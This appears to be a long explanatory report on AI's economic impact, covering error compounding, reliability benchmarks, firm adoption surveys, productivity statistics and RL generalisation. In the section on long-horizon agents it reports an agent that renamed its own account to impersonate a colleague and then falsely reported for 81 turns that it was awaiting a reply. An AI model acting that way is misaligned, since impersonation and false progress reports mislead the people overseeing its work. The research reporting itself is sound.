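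Patel himself describes a more ambitious version of this reply, in which the context holds everything an employee would see in the first six months. At his rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours would produce about two million words. Context windows already held hundreds of thousands of tokens or more when Mowshowitz wrote his reply, so storing the words looks manageable. Video of the employee's screen would take much more space.

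Using the material well is harder than storing it. Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may perform worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel also objects that the record would keep growing, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He wants deployed models to update their weights from experience, so that one customer's corrections could help the next.

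Amodei is more optimistic about learning in context. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei expects it to fall between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Mowshowitz notes a practical problem with storing what is learned in the model itself. Developers replace their models every couple of months, so that learning might be lost, whereas a new model can read written notes.

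Experience in 2026 gives only limited support to the simplest form of the notes reply. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's own graphics. That was one attempt with no feedback, so it shows that examples alone may not be enough, but not what a few months of corrections and saved notes would do. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's late-November complaint about video editing suggests that this hadn't happened, at least for him.

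The inability to learn may also not be the main obstacle in every job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thought models could do Patel's podcast tasks with some ordinary extra training, which nobody had yet made into an easy-to-use product. He wrote in mid-2025 that models were worse at software engineering than people who had only three hours to work, so months of experience could hardly explain the difference.

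Greenblatt suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do much the same through reinforcement learning, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. Models that judge their own work poorly are also less reliable, because they can't correct mistakes they haven't noticed.

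### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *N* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is *p*ᴺ. At 99% per step, a model completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls below half once a task reaches 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. This difference in reliability would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it determines whether the model is useful for the whole task.

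The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The independence assumption greatly affects the result. A model might misread the instructions for one task in 100 and get every step of it wrong, but make no mistakes on the other 99. It would also get 99% of steps right on average, but it would complete 99% of its tasks.

Fixing errors matters just as much as avoiding them. If a model makes an error at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If it fixes half of them, its chance rises to 61%.

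*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems for missed chances to repair errors. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

Another run they describe shows how this can happen. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

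The 95 runs are all failures, so they can't show how often agents fix a mistake and go on to succeed. The systems are also older than the current models, and Wang and colleagues used Claude to find the errors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that agents can recover from mistakes. Redwood expects agents to manage software projects that would take a person years, if the results are easy to check. Such a project involves many thousands of steps, so an agent that made uncorrected errors at 1% of them would almost certainly fail.

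### Failing at random or on the same tasks

METR's time horizons are another way to study how errors compound. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completed half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

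If a model's failure rate were constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

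Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish this either. Suppose an agent fails at a high constant rate on one kind of task and at a low constant rate on another. Most of its successes on long tasks will come from the second kind, so its average failure rate will seem to fall as tasks get longer, although it doesn't fall within any task.

Running the same task several times is more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Runs launched together may share technical faults, which would exaggerate the agreement. Still, models seem to fail on particular tasks more than at random, which is better for users than the simple formula suggests.

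### Easy questions sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure this kind of consistency. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a photograph of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

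The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% under the strict rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict rule. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 73.7% under the strict rule, despite its record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

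Even these results are better than random errors would produce. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Its errors must be concentrated in a few families, as METR's repeated runs also suggest.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, though that figure can't be compared with scores under the strict rule.

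Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The most common visual errors concerned position and direction, followed by counting. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and eight models all failed the same 62% of counting questions in all three runs. Failures this consistent show an inability rather than unreliability, and retrying would not fix them. This inability will hold models back more in work that depends on images or screens than in text-based work.

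### What checking costs

The time lost to errors depends largely on how much work somebody has to check. In an invented example, an accountant reconciles supplier accounts, each of which takes her 30 minutes by hand. With a model, she spends three minutes on the request and 24 minutes tracing the figures back to the invoices. If the model is right 90% of the time, she has to redo one account in ten, which adds an average of three minutes per account. The total is 30 minutes, so the model saves her no time.

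Now suppose she checks only one account in ten, and every error she misses costs the firm ten hours to put right.

| Accounts the model gets right | Average time if she checks all of them | Average time if she checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 99% | 27 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 27 minutes | 6 minutes |

If she still checks everything, a much better model saves her only three minutes. Most of the gain comes from checking less. That would be a disaster at 90%, but at 99% it cuts her time by nearly two thirds. The benchmark alone would show a rise of nine points, but not where the model became worth using.

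She could also save time with the weaker model if she knew which accounts to check. Asking the model which ones may not help much. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested how well models could predict their own performance on different kinds of visual question. Their predictions identified the harder of two kinds in only 52% to 68% of pairs, depending on the examples the models saw, compared with 50% for guessing. Her own records of the model's past errors would probably be a better guide, since models tend to keep failing at the same things.

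### Whether reliability is improving

The tasks that models can complete at a given success rate are getting longer. In METR's original data, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the length they completed half the time (207 days). But an 80% success rate still means failing one task in five, and METR had too little data to measure task lengths at higher success rates, such as 95%.

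*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds only small overall improvements in reliability over 24 months of development, based on consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and how well models predict their own success. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can take on harder tasks without becoming more consistent at the ones it already does. The paper came out in February 2026, before GPT-6 and Fable 5, so it can't show whether reliability has improved more in the newest models.

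Many jobs don't require anything close to perfection, and the people who do them now make mistakes too. Mowshowitz once found that accountants at a prestigious firm had left his city tax off his return. The example assumes that the accountant never makes a mistake by hand, which biases the comparison against the model. If she got 2% of accounts wrong and each error took the same ten hours, an account done by hand would take the firm an average of 42 minutes. Even the model that is right 90% of the time would then save about 11 minutes per account, provided her checks caught every error.

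## The view that firms adopt slowly

The accountant in the last example would gain most from a better model if she stopped checking every account. She probably can't decide that alone. Her manager has to accept the risk, and the firm has to find other work for her in the hours she saves. Many economists expect decisions like these to hold back the economic impact of AI for years, even where the models are already good enough.

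### Electric motors and computers

The usual precedent is electricity. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors became only slightly more efficient at first, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factory floors around electric power.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as Alex Imas recalls in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and much of the improvement came from retailers that had used computers to reorganise their deliveries and stock.

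These precedents are better evidence of how long firms take to reorganise around a technology than of how long they take to get access to it. A factory had to buy and install its motors, while anyone with a web browser can use a language model. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 used AI tools by late 2024, and that these tools spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a similar stage.

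### The productivity J-curve

In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson traced part of the delay to the way statisticians measure output. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology (one with uses in most industries, such as electricity) has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. This work is an investment that costs money now and pays off later. National statistics would count a new machine as output, but they mostly leave this work out. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, and its graph looks like the letter J.

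A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. Five of them spend two years working out how the firm should use AI instead of serving customers. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures make everyone 10% more productive.

| Year | Staff serving customers | Output the statistics count | Output including the new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
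| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| First | 95 | $9.5 million | $10.0 million |
| Second | 95 | $9.5 million | $10.0 million |
| Third | 100 | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |

Measured output per employee falls by 5% in the first year, although nobody is working less well. In the third year it rises by 15.8%, but the true increase is 10%.

Measured total factor productivity (TFP) remains too high after that. The procedures cost the firm $1 million of staff time. If an investment like this normally earns 20% a year, $200,000 of the extra $1 million in annual output is the return on it. Statisticians who never counted the investment attribute the whole 10% increase in output to TFP, when they should attribute only 8%.

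The uncounted investment connected with computers seems to have been large. Imas reports that when Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted for intangible investment related to hardware and software, total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level.

A typical firm is less likely to be making much hidden investment in AI today. More than half of the firms in a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026. If such a firm also spent ten times that amount in staff time on reorganising, its hidden investment would be at most $2,000 per employee, or about 1% of what an average US worker produces in a year. The top tenth of firms planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, which at the same ratio would mean at least $28,000 of hidden investment. A serious dip in measured productivity is plausible at those firms, but most others have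 hardly begun the investment that would cause one.

Firms' spending on AI also fits this view. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones, according to Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues in *AI, productivity, and work*, a later article on their survey of finance executives. They compare this spending to renting and contrast it with the investment boom in computers.

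Some evidence suggests that the extra spending matters. Imas describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms, which estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more at firms that spent more on training. The data ran from 2019 to 2024, so much of the study concerns older kinds of AI.

### Whether the upturn has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the upturn had arrived. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, and said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

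Ma (2026) explains in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the estimate relied on two figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. Healthy growth with so few new workers implied a surge in output per worker.

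Five days later the government reported GDP growth of only 1.4% for the quarter, partly because of a government shutdown. The official estimates of 2025 productivity growth that followed were lower than Brynjolfsson's.

| Date in 2026 | Productivity growth in 2025 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 2.7% | Brynjolfsson's estimate |
| 5 March | 2.2% | First official estimate |
| 24 March | 2.1% | Official revision |
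| 5 November | 2.3% | Annual revision |

The two March figures appear in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* and Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics also raised its figure for 2024, to 3.2%. Productivity therefore grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, which counts against the idea that the harvest began in 2025. Still, 2.3% is well above the average Brynjolfsson gave for the decade.

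Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, came round to Brynjolfsson's view on the day of the first official estimate. That estimate, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put growth over the year to the fourth quarter at 2.8%, but the bureau lowered it to 2.5% within three weeks. The equivalent figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 2.1%.

Brynjolfsson himself had warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board are more doubtful that AI is responsible. Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity is still small, and they agree with Syverson that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

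The Economist estimated AI's effect on productivity growth from how much people use it at work. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes the additional hours 15% to 30% more productive, it adds roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considers even this estimate too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

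Growth figures alone can't confirm the J-curve, because slow growth fits its investment phase and fast growth fits the later phase, when the investment produces returns. Supporters of the J-curve also need to show that firms made the hidden investment.

### Bottlenecks

Reorganisation matters so much because speeding up one part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

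1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 30% of a job ten times as fast, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its former time, so it gets done about 1.4 times as fast. (This is the same arithmetic as for the worker's week and benchmark-like tasks, with a speed-up in place of a fraction of the time.)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
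| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 |

In the top row, a model that works 100 times as fast as a person is barely more useful than one that works ten times as fast. Doubling the share of work that AI speeds up helps far more.

Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. The remaining work can get slower, because colleagues now have more code to review. If the other 70% of the job took 10% longer, the overall speed-up in the first example would fall from 1.37 times to 1.25 times.

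A firm can raise *s* by changing its procedures, for example by dropping a second approval for minor software changes. A developer can also raise it by building a model that handles the approval well enough for people to trust it. Some approvals exist because the work that reaches them contains mistakes, so a bottleneck doesn't always mean that the firm is slow.

### Acemoglu's bound

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has applied similar reasoning to the whole economy, and he doubts that there is a boom to wait for. He starts from Hulten's theorem, which relates a productivity gain in one activity to the size of that activity in the economy. If firms can do something that accounts for 2% of GDP at 10% lower cost, national TFP rises by about 0.2%. For AI, this gives

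increase in TFP ≈ share of GDP made up of affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

According to Fruits and Stout, Acemoglu's inputs give an increase of less than 0.66% over ten years. Different pairs of inputs can produce 0.66%, including a cost saving of 15% on tasks that make up 4.4% of GDP.

Acemoglu keeps both inputs low because he separates tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. The easy tasks have answers that someone can check objectively, while the hard ones require judgement that depends on the situation. If AI is good only at the easy tasks, the national gain stays small even after every firm has adopted it. Several years of flat statistics fit both the delayed surge that the J-curve predicts and the permanently modest effect that Acemoglu predicts.

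Other economists use higher inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI could affect about 10% of US GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades. It assumes that current tools save about 25% of labour costs on the work they affect, and that this could rise to 40%. Labour receives 53% of output in the Bureau's latest figures for US business. Multiplying these numbers gives a gain of about 1.3% in the short run (10% × 25% × 53%) and 3.2% over two decades (15% × 40% × 53%). These results are rough and depend heavily on the inputs.

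As of the end of 2026, Acemoglu's inputs look too low. Workers already used generative AI in 5.7% of their hours by the middle of 2025, and models can now complete much longer tasks. The finance executives' answers imply that AI raised productivity by 0.6% in 2025 alone, and about 85% of that, or 0.5%, counts as TFP. Even if the executives overstated the effect threefold, AI would pass Acemoglu's ten-year limit in about four years at the lower pace.

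His method also misses some gains because it counts only savings on existing tasks. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains were associated mainly with new or better products and with reaching customers more effectively, though some of those gains must be sales taken from competitors, which add nothing to national output. Carollo and colleagues note that AI already seems to be speeding up research, which could keep raising productivity long after a single round of cost savings.

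The multiplication is still a useful check on bigger claims. To raise national productivity by 10%, AI would have to cut costs by half across a fifth of the economy, or raise productivity in a way the formula does not cover.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about eight points a year, half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. The OECD expects slower growth in its member countries, from 20.3% of firms in 2025 to about 45% by the end of the decade, or roughly five points a year, as Коммерсантъ reports in *ИИ играет по-крупному*.

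The Bureau's newest figure, from responses collected between 19 October and 1 November, is slightly lower, with 24.2% of firms answering yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But the Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", following an order from President Trump, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The dip is therefore poor evidence that firms are giving up on AI.

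Other surveys report much higher use. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, compares the Bureau's figure of roughly 17% for March 2026 with the 88% that the consulting firm McKinsey reported the previous November. It attributes much of the gap to the samples, since McKinsey surveys whichever organisations respond, and many of them are large corporations.

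Counting firms can give a very different adoption rate from counting workers, because nearly all firms are small but most people work for large ones. Suppose a town has one company with 900 employees, which uses AI, and nine shops with ten employees each, which don't. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its employees work for a firm that does.

The United States resembles this town, but less extremely. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). They also use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that by early October 2026, the Bureau's figures for AI use averaged 40.7% for these firms and 23.3% for firms with fewer than five employees.

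Most of the main estimates date from the end of 2025, so they are easy to compare.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | Organisations in its sample that use AI | 88% |

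Allen thinks the results probably vary mainly because the surveys sample differently and count different things. Those differences can't fully explain the variation. The 32% from the Census Bureau paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) is 46 points below the 78%, even though both figures are weighted toward large firms and cover almost the same months.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points. Senior executives answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and they may know more about their firm's AI use than the Bureau's respondents do. Allen adds that executives may also feel pressure to say they are using AI.

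Surveying keen owners can skew adoption figures as much as surveying large companies. Among small businesses that had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), more than three times the Bureau's figure for small firms. Only 15% of the programme's businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

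How much a firm uses AI matters more for its productivity than whether it uses any. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, and that these were less than a third of all workers who used it for their jobs. Payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, show that spending on AI varies even more widely. In October 2026, 56.8% of the firms it tracks paid for AI, according to Inc. Russia, but the median firm spent only $16.32 per employee a month. Among the top 1%, the median was about $10,200.

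Ramp's customers are more comfortable with digital tools than the average business. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the figures also miss free tools and AI features inside other software. But $16.32 a month comes to $196 a year, very close to the Atlanta Fed's figure for the median firm. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of its customers provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from firms in the sample. AI companies can therefore grow quickly while most businesses change little.

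This evidence supports the view that adoption is shallow, but it doesn't show that firms are slow. TechInformed reported that just over 20% of businesses at the end of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms seem to be adopting AI about as quickly as they plan to.

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives whose firms had not invested in AI by 2025 what was holding them back. The main answers included untrained workers and privacy, which both fit the view that firms adopt slowly. They also included immature technology and doubts about what AI could do, which fit that view less well, because a firm that waits because the product isn't good enough yet has no adoption problem to fix.

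Even rapid adoption may change little at first. Imas describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. The study didn't measure output directly, so it might still have risen, but access and training alone had not transformed these workplaces.

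### Would AI workers spread faster than new hires?

In December 2025 Patel called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most work requires. He argued that firms hire people all the time, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb whatever the company's other AI workers had learned.

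Hiring a person is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. A firm that already trusted one copy of a model could start another without that risk. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants can join an economy immediately if new arrivals need so long to fit in.

Patel expected that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI workers of this quality if they existed, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He said AI companies' revenue fell short by four orders of magnitude, though the gap was probably closer to three. By July 2026 it had narrowed to between two and three, which is still more than a hundredfold.

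One reply is that an AI can read all of a firm's files in minutes only if someone gives it permission. Those files include salaries, legal advice and customers' personal data, and few firms would show all of that to a new employee on the first day. Making the AI more capable doesn't solve this problem, and its ability to copy everything it reads may make the problem worse.

Liability also slows adoption. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can be held to account along with the firm, but a model can't, so the firm will want a person to approve the model's work. If checking and signing take a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, even a perfect model can't make the job more than ten times as fast. Baily and colleagues list regulation among the common barriers to adoption, along with skill shortages and high costs.

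Hiring risk also remains when a firm uses AI models. A bad employee causes trouble in one job, but if a firm runs 1,000 copies of a model, a single fault can cause the same trouble in 1,000 jobs at once. The firm also has to test each new version before trusting it as much as the last.

A weaker reply is that much of what experienced staff know isn't written down, such as which customer always pays late and which manager has to hear about a problem first. New employees don't know these things either, but they learn them by asking and watching. An AI that can't do the same lacks an ability that people have, which is Patel's point.

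The need to redesign work better explains why the gains from AI might be limited at first than why adoption would be slow. An AI worker could take over an existing job without any redesign, just as an electric motor could replace a steam engine. Firms might adopt such workers quickly and still need years to learn how to organise them better.

Patel's argument concerns an AI that can do a whole job, while the economists mostly describe tools that can do part of one. When a tool can't learn the rest of a job, someone has to rearrange the job around it, which takes time. A model's weaknesses can therefore cause slow adoption, even though people treat the two as competing explanations for AI's limited economic impact. Permissions and liability would still delay the adoption of a far more capable AI, though probably much more in medicine than in marketing.

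AI adoption in software supports Patel's side. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose in October 2026. Many of these firms must have the same lawyers and security rules in their other departments, so general caution can't explain why programmers adopted AI first. But programming has other advantages, such as automatic tests that catch some errors before anyone is liable for them.

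Customer support may be the next field to adopt AI. Its share of AI spending in Ramp's data rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, far faster than factories switched to electric motors. But a few heavy spenders could account for much of that rise, and a large share of spending doesn't mean that most support desks have changed how they work.

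## Whether skills trained by reinforcement learning carry over to other work

Engineering departments spend the most on AI, and programming was one of the first subjects in which developers used RL. If that training carried over easily to other work, lawyers and accountants would benefit from it too. Sutskever's explanation requires that it carry over poorly. In the toy model of targeted training, this means a low *t*, the fraction of a gain that carries over.

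The value of *t* depends on how far the new work is from the training. A model trained on school arithmetic problems might next face new problems of the same kind, much harder mathematics, a familiar problem with an unusual rule, or a request to review a lease. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for all of these. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from tasks close to the training, such as shopping on eBay after practising on Amazon.

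### New questions of the same kind

Many benchmarks have a training set, which anyone may use to improve a model, and a separate test set for scoring it. A good score on the test set is supposed to show that the model has learned more than the answers to the training questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how much this separation achieves, using two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They used RL to train one copy of each model on a benchmark's training questions and another copy, which they call the oracle, on its test questions. They then scored both copies on the test questions.

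If *A*₁ is the accuracy of the copy that used the training questions and *A*₂ is the oracle's accuracy, the Oracle Performance Gap is

(*A*₂ − *A*₁) ÷ *A*₂

On GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, the smaller oracle scored 87.98% and the other copy scored 87.04%, which is 1.07% lower in relative terms.

The gap is small partly because the model already scored 83.02% before any of this training, so comparing the improvements is more informative. Normal training added 4.02 points, which is 81% of the 4.96 points that training on the test questions added. In every other case in the main experiment, the share was at least 95%.

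| Benchmark and model size | Before training | After training questions | After test questions | Oracle Performance Gap | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 83.02% | 87.04% | 87.98% | 1.07% | 81% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% | 101% |
| HeadQA, 7 billion | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% | 98% |

HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish medical exams, is the most convincing of these. Training raised the model's score by 23 points on questions it had never seen.

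The gap was much larger when Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 64.2% after imitating solutions to the test questions and 42.0%, about 35% lower, after imitating solutions to the training questions. Both scores were worse than the model's score before training. A model that imitates solutions can memorise them. In RL, a model gets only a score for its own attempt, which probably explains why practising on the exact test questions helped so little.

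Chen and colleagues conclude that a separate test set no longer reveals much about generalisation. Their result also means that skills learned through RL carry over almost completely to new questions of the same kind. A developer that trains on close imitations of an evaluation can therefore expect nearly the same score as one that trains on the evaluation itself, without any of the evaluation's questions in its training data.

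### Harder problems and altered rules

Chen and colleagues sorted the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The copy of the larger model trained on the easiest problems got 52% of the hardest ones right, the same as before training. Training on the hardest problems raised that to 64%.

They also argue that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones, but the larger model's results give little support for this. Its accuracy on the easiest problems was 95.5% before it practised on the hardest ones and 94.5% afterwards. The smaller model did improve on both the easiest and the hardest problems. In a separate test, practice on the easiest level raised its accuracy on the hardest from 22.5% to 32.5%, and practice on the hardest raised it to 47.5%. Those gains are probably inflated, because for each trained copy of the model,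 the researchers kept the version that scored best on that same test.

In another experiment, the models trained on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and were then tested on groups of 80 problems, each group less similar to the training problems than the one before. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and 5 points on the middle one, but lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80, so the losses could be due to chance. The steady decline is harder to attribute to chance because both models showed it.

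Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held. In one problem, the model had to find the number of divisors of 12 by adding 3 and 2, which are normally multiplied. The right answer under the new rule was 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6. On problems like this, the larger model's accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. A model that falls back on the usual rule would cause trouble at a firm with unusual procedures. But the researchers don't report how the models did on the rewritten problems before training, so the weakness may have nothing to do with RL.

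Task difficulty was much less of an obstacle to transfer for agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 in five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a search engine. Training the larger model on only the shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, slightly below the 81.4% it reached when trained on the hard tasks.

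Much of what the model learned was probably how to use the shop, such as what to type into the search box, which is the same for easy and hard purchases. In competition mathematics, by contrast, the hardest problems need ideas that the easy ones never use. Skills learned on easy tasks can therefore carry over almost completely or hardly at all to harder tasks in the same field, depending on what the harder tasks require.

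### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning (RL) carry over to other subjects. It compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points in other subjects.

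Individual models varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even at the subjects they had trained on, and six improved at subjects they had not trained on. A coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, but a version with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points both in programming and elsewhere. The median model gained 1.7 points in the subjects it had trained on and lost 2.5 in the rest.

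The 18 models also differed in their training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Those gains correspond to a *t* of about 0.2, the lower of the two values in the toy model.

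Whether skills carry over seems to depend on the subject. Among the 18 models, those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on knowledge-intensive reasoning. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and programming proceed by strict logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting documents. If they are right, extensive training in the subjects that are easiest to grade does little for most professional work.

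The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-intensive reasoning itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that law, medicine and finance have too little in common for practice at one to help with another. If so, a developer would need separate training for each profession.

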